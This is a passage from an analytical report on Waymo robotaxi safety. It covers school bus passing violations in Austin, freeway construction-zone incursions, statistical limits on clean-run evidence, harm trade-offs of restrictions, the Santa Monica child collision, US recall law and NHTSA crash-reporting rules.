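Waymo responded to the query by saying that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Waymo's and NHTSA's statements are both true if the later incidents fell mainly between mid-November and the end of March, and the pass on 25 March fits that timing.

How much a clean run proves depends on the number of encounters in it. If a car breaks the rule in a share *p* of encounters, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately

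*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean encounters, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean encounters.

A single violation doesn't ruin the test, but it does make it longer.

| Violations seen in *n* encounters | 95% upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 |
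|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 7,800 |

The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on the violation rate during Waymo's clean run. The period from the beginning of April to 9 November lasted about 32 weeks, including about 20 weeks of school term in Austin. Waymo's Senate testimony implied 160 to 720 school bus encounters a week in the city, or 3,200 to 14,400 over those 20 weeks. The upper limit would therefore be between 0.09% and 0.02%. Even the higher figure is below every estimate for Austin's human drivers in the earlier comparison.

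Luck is unlikely to explain the absence of new citations. The district recorded about six passes in the nine weeks of school between the update and 10 February. At that rate, 20 weeks would bring about 13 more, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 500,000. Something evidently changed in the spring. Either the cars got better at stopping or met fewer buses, or citations stopped reflecting what the cars did.

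Some passes may never appear in the citation count. A pass leads to a citation only if the bus has a working camera, the vendor's staff and the district's police both judge it an offence, and the notice reaches Waymo. If 40% of passes meet all these conditions, the upper limit rises to between 0.05% and 0.23%. Passes from late October may also not have led to a notice by 9 November. Citation counts are also inconsistent. According to Bot Mutiny, the public part of NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, although Waymo had tied 12 to the original fault and the district had 19 passes on video.

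The count should include only encounters in places where a citation was possible. If the whole fleet met 2,000 buses a week, it had 40,000 encounters in those 20 weeks, and an analyst who counted them all could put the upper limit at one pass in 13,000 encounters. But if only Austin was sending citations, about nine tenths of those encounters could never have produced one, and the limit would be about 12 times too low.

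The starting date also matters, because a count that begins after the last failure leaves out every failure. Counted from 17 November, when the fix was complete, Austin's record is at least seven passes in about 35 weeks of school, or up to 0.13% of encounters. Starting in April makes sense if Waymo changed something around then, but then the November update didn't stop the passes, and Waymo should say which later change did.

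### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In this case, the company pulled its cars back while it worked on a repair. The spring dates in the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
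| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo limited freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 driving systems and changed the software |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |

The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's April measures targeted freeway closures, but they evidently didn't cover a car that drove between cones from the next lane. An evaluator who checked only whether cars still drove past closed ramps in Phoenix could have approved the April fix a day before the May incidents.

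The May pause covered several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A clean record during such a pause doesn't show that a fix worked, because the rule of three gives no upper limit on the violation rate when *n*, the number of trials, is zero.

Waymo returned to the freeways quickly. On 17 June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) still described the remedy as under development, and Waymo promised an update once the remedy was in place in the version of the recall report it filed that day. The July version dates the first installations to 16 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, nine days after those installations, and the last car received the software on 29 June. Waymo may have tested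 the new software thoroughly in simulation or with specialists aboard, but the report doesn't give the number of construction zones tried or the failure rate. It also doesn't specify whether the first cars back on the freeways all had the new software.

The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and give a car more remote assistance if it entered one anyway. Some of these measures keep cars out of a zone and others limit the danger once they are in, so whether the fix worked depends on how success is defined. The recall report describes the defect as entering a construction zone *and* driving at speed in it, so a car that crept into a closed lane and called for help might not count as a failure of the remedy, even though it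 would still have entered a space where people may be working.

### California's freeway ban

The fix had been in every Waymo car for about four months when three of them drove into the closure on Highway 101. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, on Interstate 280, a Highway Patrol officer who was holding back traffic swerved in front of a Waymo car to make it slow down.

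The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November and made it public on the 17th. It had found that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The department's spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The DMV thus judged the repair by its outcome, without waiting to learn whether the cars on Highway 101 had the same internal fault as the cars in May. According to Rivers, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, which suggests that the June remedy was insufficient.

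Seven Waymo cars entered the Bay Area construction zones on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. When several cars running the same software make the same mistake at one place, the most likely explanation is that the software reliably makes it there. Potter reports that Waymo called these episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the counts suggest they were not.

This clustering also weakens the evidence from clean runs. The rule of three assumes independent encounters, but 300 cars passing one well-marked closure correctly are closer to one success than to 300. For construction zones, an evaluator should count separate closures. If the cars handled 50 different closures without a mistake, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6% of closures, however many cars drove past each one.

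The rule can also be applied when only the length of a run is known. If a period passes with no violations, the 95% upper limit is three violations per period of that length, assuming the cars keep driving as much as before. Freeway driving resumed 19 weeks before the Burlingame incident. Even if there had been no incursions in those 19 weeks, the record would have been compatible with one about every six weeks.

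After the order, Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere else "to evaluate our performance". It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on surface streets continue.

Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. As of 18 November, the department had given no timetable, and the pause elsewhere was still in force. KQED says the order covers testing as well as service, while Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Both can be right if the only testing the order covers is driverless.

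Tests with a specialist aboard can supply the missing encounters, but an attentive specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones. Because these takeovers can hide software failures, testers need to replay each one in simulation to see whether the car would have entered the zone.

### A procedure for the next fix

1. Define the outcome before the software goes out, in terms that don't depend on the cause. "Any part of the car enters a lane closed by cones or signs, at any speed" would have covered every construction-zone incursion in the table. The evaluator should also state the highest acceptable rate in advance, because that determines how many encounters the test needs.

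2. Count encounters from the day each car receives the fix, using records that don't depend on the car having recognised the situation. Bus schedules and lists of road closures are good places to start. The count should leave out school holidays and places where nobody would have detected a violation.

3. Include the human helpers. The evaluator can send remote agents recorded scenes in the middle of a normal shift, without telling them which ones are tests, and count a wrong answer that would move the car as a violation. The scenes should include difficult ones, such as a loading bus that other drivers are ignoring.

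4. Test each release again. The software release of August 2025 turned a feature that had caused no such trouble into a cause of illegal passes, so a good result for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. At 2,000 school bus encounters a week, the full fleet would reach 3,000 in about ten days, but a trial on 5% of the cars would take 30 weeks. Before a wide rollout, the evaluator therefore has to rely mainly on simulation, replaying every known failure with small variations, and then start the road count again once the release reaches the whole fleet.

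## Weighing a violation class against a good crash record

By autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were injuring far fewer people per mile than human drivers, but they were also passing stopped school buses in Austin. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during bus hours because the cars kept breaking a clear rule. Waymo argued from the cars' lower total harm and kept them on the road while its engineers worked on the fault.

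### The argument from total harm

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that people expect autonomous cars to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wants "progress, not perfection" to be the standard and wants officials to judge the cars on data from millions of miles rather than one viral video.

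The best argument for letting robotaxis keep driving while engineers spend a few weeks repairing the fault is that a suspension would hurt people. Most riders would still travel, usually in a car with a human driver who is several times as likely to injure someone, although nobody could say afterwards who was hurt because of the suspension. An illegal pass that touches nobody, by contrast, does no physical harm.

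Adkins's point is a good response to a viral video, but it is less convincing for 19 passes in one school term, which are not an isolated incident. The insurance institute's study he welcomed covers only collisions, as Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes, so it can't show how the cars behave at a bus. Adkins also says that officials need tools to "identify emerging safety issues", which a crash rate does poorly.

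Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, offers a more specific defence in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. After looking into the Austin cases, he thought that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them and that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same, which is a fair warning about how to define the class. He also said that because Waymo can patch the whole fleet, "it shouldn't repeat the same error twice." The total-harm argument depends on this, because it excuses a fault only while the fault is being repaired. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete.

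### Koopman's argument

Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who compared Waymo's violations per car with those of human drivers, bases his argument on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a company commits to its cars driving safely. Waymo had included stopped school buses in that domain, but its cars were mishandling them. Koopman concludes that Waymo should have moved these buses outside the domain early in the series of incidents, until it could show that its cars handled them. The cars would then avoid stopped school buses as far as possible and shut down safely if they met one.

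He suggests that Waymo could do this by avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times, putting safety drivers in cars near buses, or having the cars treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its signals appear to show. The last option would probably have prevented the January pass on East Oltorf Street, where the car asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were on.

When a bus pulls up in front of a car, a safe shutdown is nearly the same as obeying the law, which answers the objection that the car can't leave its domain at that point. A car that doesn't recognise the bus is a harder problem, because it won't detect that it has left its domain. Only keeping the cars away from bus stops, or putting a human in the driver's seat, would help with that.

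Koopman also responds to the argument that Waymo's cars save lives. He imagines a driver who contests a ticket for illegally passing a stopped school bus by telling the court that they have done it dozens of times without hitting a child. No court would accept that defence. The example shows that a clean record doesn't excuse the violation, but not that a suspension would make the streets safer. When a court takes away one bad driver's licence, it doesn't expect a worse driver to take over the trips, but a city that suspends Waymo probably should expect worse drivers to replace it.

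He also criticizes the broader idea that a car is safe if it causes less total harm than the drivers it replaces, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262, the main engineering standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, instead defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Carmakers usually apply the standard one hazard at a time, so good performance on one hazard doesn't offset bad performance on another.

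Koopman (2024), in a set of slides, proposes widening the definition of risk to include a pattern of losses, weighted by how much the consequences matter to the people affected. He told Autonomous Vehicle International that developers should make a car acceptable first, and only then optimise its safety or profitability. To be acceptable, a car must meet several constraints at once. Koopman and Widen (2024) name some of them in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, including that the computer must not drive negligently and that the technology must not shift risk from one group of people to another.

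Taken literally, a constraint applies no matter how much harm enforcing it causes, so one unmet constraint could keep a fleet parked while human drivers injured hundreds of people in its place. Koopman mostly avoids this problem by asking Waymo to shrink its domain instead of shutting down. His practical disagreement with Waymo is therefore about how much driving to give up, and a rough calculation can show how much harm that would cause.

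### What a suspension would have cost

The calculation covers the twelve and a half weeks of the Austin term in which the district found 19 passes. It uses these assumptions:

- Waymo's cars drove two million miles in Austin, going by the city's share of the fleet's mileage.
- Human drivers would have had 3.25 injury crashes per million miles there and Waymo's cars had 0.52, as the company's data page implies. Each million miles then prevents 2.73 injury crashes, or 5.46 over the term.
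- The crash advantage is the same at all hours and on all streets.
- The chance that an illegal pass injures someone is either one in 500 or one in 50, the same guesses as for the invented fleet.

Austin ISD wanted the cars off the road for 8 hours and 10 minutes each school day. Over five school days, that adds up to 24% of the hours in the week. Robotaxis are busier then than in the middle of the night, so suppose they drive 30% of their miles during those hours. A narrower restriction would keep the cars away from schools and scheduled bus stops during the same hours. Suppose it removes 5% of the miles and prevents 90% of the passes.

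For each option, the net number of injury crashes prevented is

*B* × (1 − *s*) − *V* × (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *B* is the 5.46 crashes prevented with no restriction, *s* is the share of miles given up, *V* is the 19 passes, *a* is the share of passes avoided, and *h* is the chance that a pass injures someone.

| Option | Illegal passes | Net crashes prevented if one pass in 500 injures | If one in 50 injures |
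|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 5.42 | 5.08 |
| Avoid schools and bus stops in bus hours | 2 | 5.18 | 5.15 |
| Stop citywide in bus hours | 0 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Full suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full suspension is by far the worst option. The district's request keeps 70% of the benefit, and the narrow restriction keeps about 95%. The narrow restriction and no change differ by only a fraction of one crash, and which is better depends on a number nobody has measured.

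Each restriction breaks even when *h* equals the benefit lost divided by the passes avoided. A full suspension would break even only if about one pass in 3.5 injured someone, and the citywide stop only if one in 12 did. Those rates are not believable, because even at one in 12, the roughly 8,000 illegal passes recorded by Austin's cameras would have injured more than 600 people. The narrow restriction breaks even at one in 63, which is harder to rule out.

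### Assumptions that change the answer

The narrow restriction keeps most of the benefit only if it removes few miles. If Austin's bus stops were so close together that robotaxis had to avoid half the city's streets, the restriction could lose as much of the benefit as the district's request. It would also lose most of the benefit if the crashes that robotaxis prevent were heavily concentrated around schools and bus stops in those hours. To account for half of the total benefit, the 5% of miles it removes would have to prevent 19 times as many crashes per mile as the rest. The miles removed by the citywide stop would have to prevent only 2.3 times as many, so the estimate that the stop keeps 70% of the benefit is less secure.

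The calculation also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty. If the share was the same in Austin and riders would otherwise have driven their own cars, each million robotaxi miles replaced only about 521,000 human ones, and the benefit falls from 2.73 crashes to about 1.17. The narrow restriction would then break even at about one pass in 150. If riders would have called an Uber instead, the adjustment is much smaller, because those cars also drive empty some of the time. A rider who took a city bus would be safer still. Streetsblog USA cites transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

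The table also simplifies in the suspensions' favour by counting all 19 passes as prevented, though the human drivers who took over the trips would have passed some school buses themselves. They might have passed about as many, based on the camera figures. This problem affects the narrow restriction less, because a robotaxi that takes a detour still carries its passenger, so no human driver takes over the trip.

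Waymo quickly restricted its cars after the San Antonio flood and the freeway construction-zone incidents. Avoiding floods loses Waymo little business, while morning and afternoon rides are probably a large part of its business, which may explain why it treated school buses differently. Losing those rides would be a reason for a narrower restriction, though, and Waymo doesn't seem to have offered the district one.

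### What a count of injuries leaves out

Crashes lag behind violations, sometimes by years. At 1.5 bus passes a week and one injury in 500 passes, the expected wait for the first injury in Austin would be 333 school weeks, or about nine years. A company that waited for its crash record to get worse before acting would let its cars keep passing buses that whole time. With a fleet ten times as large, the expected wait would be about a year, so an existing fault becomes more urgent as the fleet grows, even if the cars drive no worse.

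The table also counts a child hit by a car as one injury crash, the same as a driver with a sore neck. If one struck child counts as much as ten ordinary injury crashes, the narrow restriction breaks even at one injury in 630 passes instead of one in 63, and it is better than no change under both guesses about *h*. The citywide stop would still need about one in 120 to break even. Whether the narrow restriction is worth having therefore depends on how much more a child's injury should count, which is a moral judgement. If one pass in 500 injures someone, no plausible weight justifies the full suspension, because a child's injury would have to count for more than 140 ordinary ones.

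The people who benefit are also partly different from the people at risk. Koopman and Widen give an example from San Francisco, where 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents the fire department reported happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. In Austin, the extra risk falls on children getting off school buses, who had no say.

Those children also gain from careful robotaxis when they cross other streets. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about 0.32 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, or 0.63 over the two million miles in Austin. If one injured pedestrian in ten is a child, the cars prevent about 0.06 injuries to children, while the 19 passes would cause between 0.04 and 0.38. These estimates are very rough, and they again count passes against Waymo that human drivers might have made in its place. Even so, they show that a fleet that is clearly good for the city as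 a whole could still be bad for children on foot.

However, plenty of rule-breaking does little harm, and suspending a fleet over parking tickets would be absurd. Even Koopman's approach needs some estimate of danger to decide which rules justify a restriction. But regulators sometimes act on minor breaches before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, as many human drivers do. The school bus rule is an easier case because it protects children a driver may be unable to see, and obeying it delays the car by a minute or so.

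### The collision in Santa Monica

The pass on East Oltorf Street in Austin was a violation that didn't lead to a crash. Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, but nobody has yet established that the car broke a rule.

The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Five vehicles were lined up for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, ran between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, and collided with the right side of the Waymo's front end. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

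Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the collision as evidence for the company's system. The car braked to under 6 mph before it touched her, and Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

But the comparison is about reactions "in this same situation", which presumably means starting from the same 17 mph. It doesn't test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6²), but only 225 for stopping from 15 mph (15²). A car doing 15 mph would therefore have stopped before it reached the girl, if she had appeared the same distance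 ahead and it had braked equally hard.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was careful enough given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and into what it did after the impact. The California DMV and the Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo. As of early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion.

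People immediately drew opposite lessons from the crash. According to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of a local parents' safety group said more Waymo cars, together with better street design, would make the streets safer for children. The Teamsters union, which also objects to robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs, called on California to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely.

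One collision is weak evidence for either conclusion. It adds one to a record of about 180 injury crashes, and it depended on a girl running out at a particular moment. The 19 bus passes hurt nobody, but they show what the cars tended to do in a situation that comes up every school day. To get the same kind of evidence from Santa Monica, an evaluator would have to count how often Waymo's cars drive past a line of stopped cars outside a school at more than 15 mph, whether or not a child runs out. Much of that driving would be legal, so a count of traffic violations would miss it.

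### What the law means by unreasonable risk

Under US law, NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle has a defect and that defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. It doesn't have to show that the fleet is worse than human drivers. NHTSA (2016) explained both tests in guidance that covers self-driving software. The guidance isn't binding itself, but it summarises binding court decisions.

A defect can consist of a "significant number of failures" in normal use. The number only has to be more than trivial, and the threshold depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, the importance of the part and the severity of the harm. If engineers know the cause, NHTSA doesn't need to count failures. It considers a known hazard in software a defect even if the hazard has never caused a failure on the road.

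A defect usually poses an unreasonable risk only if it is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in future. Courts have accepted less for serious hazards. In a case about carburettors that could start engine fires, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonable. Because the test concerns future harm, it doesn't matter whether anybody has been hurt yet or whether the number of failures is falling. So Waymo's statement, reported by St-Pierre, that it has had no school bus citations since March would not on its own rule out a finding of unreasonable risk.

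The case closest to the dispute over averages is *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), which concerned Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. A steering part called the pitman arm could break, and the driver then lost control. General Motors argued that this happened only at low speeds, as in parking. Its expert predicted two injuries among the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road, and less than a 1% chance of a single death. The D.C. Circuit still held that the risk was unreasonable, because the part failed unusually often, had failed in cars on the road, and left the driver without steering when it broke.

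NHTSA's guidance also quotes that case for the principle that a systematic defect, prevalent in a class of vehicles, is on its face an unreasonable risk. The quoted words come from Judge Leventhal's partial dissent, although the majority said it agreed with much of his opinion. He contrasted such defects with the occasional "lemon", which he considered part of the ordinary danger of driving. He was writing about the failure of a vital component, and he would have let the manufacturer rebut the presumption of unreasonable risk by showing that the failures happened where they were not dangerous.

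Waymo said its sensors kept working while the cars passed buses, which resembles such a rebuttal, but the company filed the recall anyway. The two legal tests don't settle how much a company's cars should drive before a repair works. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's total benefits against its total harm in these decisions. A record of 82% fewer injury crashes would therefore be a weak defence against a school bus recall, though it is still a good reason to keep any restriction on the cars narrow.

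## What autonomous vehicle safety reports disclose

Waymo hasn't published how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered, and every estimate of how often the cars pass them depends on that number. No rule requires Waymo to disclose it. American law requires robotaxi companies to report a good deal about crashes but very little about traffic violations.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo publishes four data files with its crash figures, containing its miles in each city, a list of its crashes, the comparison with human drivers, and a map grid of human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles. The list gives each crash's federal report number, so researchers can look up the public account. The files also cover minor collisions, which the charts on the page leave out. Readers who doubt the reported 82% reduction in injury crashes can recalculate it with different assumptions.

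The files contain nothing comparable about traffic rules.

| Item | Waymo's data page, through June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Miles | 271.3 million driverless miles, by city |
| Crashes by severity | Any injury, airbag deployment, serious injury or death |
| Crashes by type | 11 types |
| Violations by class | Not found |
| Encounters | Not found |
| Results by software version | Not found (the page pools all releases) |
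| Human benchmark | For crashes only |
| Raw data | Four files on crashes and miles |

The table leaves out Tesla, Zoox, Aurora and the Chinese robotaxi operators, so it can't show whether any of them discloses more. Teoh and colleagues found that other companies with Level 4 vehicles release no mileage figures or very limited ones. On Waymo's page, their colleague David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, praises the company's openness and hopes others will follow.

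Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, which is a fair reason. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and over 36,000 people die on the roads. That rate would produce about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles, and a count of zero or six could easily be due to chance.

The lack of software versions is harder to excuse. Waymo's crash list gives the date of each crash, so a researcher could count the crashes while a certain release was in use. But the mileage file gives only a running total for each city, so subtracting one edition's total from the next usually gives the miles for a full quarter. The release that made cars pull away from school buses was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025, so its miles are split across two quarterly totals that also include miles driven on other software.

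Pooling the releases makes sense for serious crashes because they are rare, but violations are more common. There were nineteen school bus passes in one term, compared with three serious-injury crashes in the fleet's entire history, so a violation rate for a single release could be fairly precise.

Waymo's September 2026 announcement referred readers to a paper with the company's acceptance criteria for releases, but the data page doesn't give the results of applying them to any particular release. The page also cites an outside audit that found Waymo's remote assistance programme in line with industry best practice. It doesn't give the number of questions the remote agents answer or how often they get one wrong. A wrong answer from a remote agent sent a car past a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

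### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 companies to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current reporting triggers, which are broader for an automated driving system than for a Level 2 system.

| Event | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
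| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Other crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | The following month | No report |
| Cheaper crash in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle | The following month | No report |
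| Cheaper crash in which another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, so it can't wait to confirm the facts before reporting the crash.

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025, with the order's third amendment. Until then, an ADS company had to report even the slightest contact, including a light bump from behind while the robotaxi stood at a red light. The amendment eliminated most of those reports. It also ended the requirement for different companies to report the same crash, dropped the monthly notice that there was nothing to report, and extended the deadline for the worst crashes from one day to five.

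An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare the number of federal reports before and after that date. If a third of a company's earlier reports were of light bumps to a stationary car, its total would immediately fall by a third even though its cars drove the same way.

The amendment also removed the postcode from the reporting form. NHTSA put it back in September 2025, but Waymo's crash file has no postcodes for the months in between. Those months include the first weeks of the Austin school term, so readers can't use postcodes to look for crashes near schools in that period.

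The order may no longer cover one kind of injury. Suppose a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi from behind, causes $800 of damage, and sees a doctor about a sore neck two days later. No ambulance came and no airbag deployed, so none of the triggers in the table clearly applies. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, and NHTSA also writes that an injury still makes such a crash reportable, but the detailed trigger is transport to a hospital. The gap is probably small, because damage to a car covered in sensors rarely costs as little as $800.

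### What the reports have produced

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 Level 2 crashes from June through December 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The crash-reporting order is evidently an effective way to find defects that show up in crashes.

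The agency told the White House budget office to expect 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, which looks much too high. The 517 reports came in over about six and a half months, a pace of roughly 950 a year, and the California State Assembly counted 927 in the 12 months before June 2026. Robotaxi fleets are growing fast, but annual crash reports would have to rise almost sixfold to reach the forecast.

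Federal agencies need the budget office's approval to collect information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The office last approved NHTSA's collection in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for three more years, after reading 14 comments on the order and deciding to leave it unchanged. In July the agency still described the reports as compulsory, and it is drafting a rule that would add them to its permanent regulations.

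### Why NHTSA won't ask for more

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect near-misses, total mileage or details such as the timing of traffic signals. NHTSA declined all of these because it sees the order as an early warning of defects and doesn't want to use it to compare companies. Reports of near-misses "where no physical impact occurred" would add to the reporting burden, and the agency says it can demand mileage or anything else once it investigates.

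The argument that reporting is too burdensome is reasonable for near-misses, which are hard to define. Two engineers could watch a car brake for a cyclist and disagree about whether that was a near-miss. It is a poor argument against reporting mileage, because a company that bills passengers by the trip knows how far its cars drive and could report one number per city per month.

A named class of violation is easier to define than a near-miss because the law already supplies most of the definition. It is harder to count than mileage because someone has to look at the recordings. After Tesla searched its records for the red-light investigation, it still had about four weeks of manual checking to do. A company that designed its logs from the beginning to count red-light violations would need much less checking, but it would still need some.

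NHTSA also says that it doesn't rely on the order alone, since it reads complaints and the news. It opened the school bus case, for example, based on one media report. But the case also shows the weakness of this approach, because Austin's bus cameras had been recording Waymo cars for weeks by then, and the school district searched its footage for a pattern in one company's driving only after the Atlanta video.

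### What companies can keep confidential

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, objects most strongly to withholding the written description. It accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be one.

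The missing software version is at least as great a loss for anyone studying systematic faults. Without it, outsiders can't sort the federal crash reports by software release, so they can't fill in what Waymo's own page leaves out. The written description also matters because it often contains facts that the form has no field for. Teoh and colleagues note that the database uses the same code whether a human was steering the car remotely or only advising it. That difference can determine whether the software was at fault.

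NHTSA answers that it must follow the law on confidential information, that it has already narrowed what companies can claim as confidential, and that it will keep reviewing their claims. It also says it can't share the withheld material with state governments. Texas could therefore license or investigate a robotaxi company without being able to see which software its cars were running when they crashed in the state.

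Consumer Reports also criticises the rule that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. A company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may learn of very few. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford did collect data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but hadn't designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to find their crashes.

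NHTSA's reply that notice can come from any source doesn't address the complaint, which is about companies that avoid having a source. Still, this problem mainly affects privately owned cars. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, monitors it constantly and has to retrieve any car that can't drive, so it would find it hard to avoid learning of a serious crash.

In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of 2,228 American adults said companies should have to report collisions and "other incidents that jeopardize safety", which would presumably include driving past a loading school bus. But in its letter, the organisation doesn't ask NHTSA to add such incidents to the order, and its proposals would improve only the reporting of crashes.

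### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, suppliers and autonomous vehicle developers, told NHTSA in May that it objects to continuing the crash-reporting order in its present form, mainly because of the work involved. NHTSA allows two hours for each report and estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year for an expected 110 companies, or about 175 hours each. The Alliance says this estimate leaves out most of the work, because a company has to screen every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under another rule.

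The Alliance is right that screening takes time, but it doesn't say how much. At the pace of late 2025, companies would file about 2,400 crash reports a year, which would take 4,800 hours. If screening one claim takes 15 minutes, 18,000 claims add 4,500 hours, for a total of less than half of NHTSA's estimate. If it takes an hour, the total is 22,800 hours and the Alliance has a point. Much of that work would concern Level 2 systems, which the Alliance wants to exempt entirely. The Alliance gives no separate figure for driverless cars.

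The Alliance also complains that the data are little use for comparing systems, because nobody divides the crashes by the number of vehicles or miles. That is correct, and IIHS has the same complaint. But IIHS concludes that companies should have to report their mileage, while the Alliance doesn't include mileage in its recommended changes. The Alliance would support a national data repository if Congress or the regulator also barred states and cities from requiring their own reports.

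It also proposes dropping the remaining ADS crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. These are now the crashes in which the automated car hit something or crashed by itself, and even minor ones can be informative. One of Waymo's earlier recalls concerned cars that drove into chains and gates, and a collision with a chain can show that the software fails to detect it without causing much damage.

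On confidentiality, the Alliance's letter offers no defence of the three redactions and no objection to them.

### California's new reports

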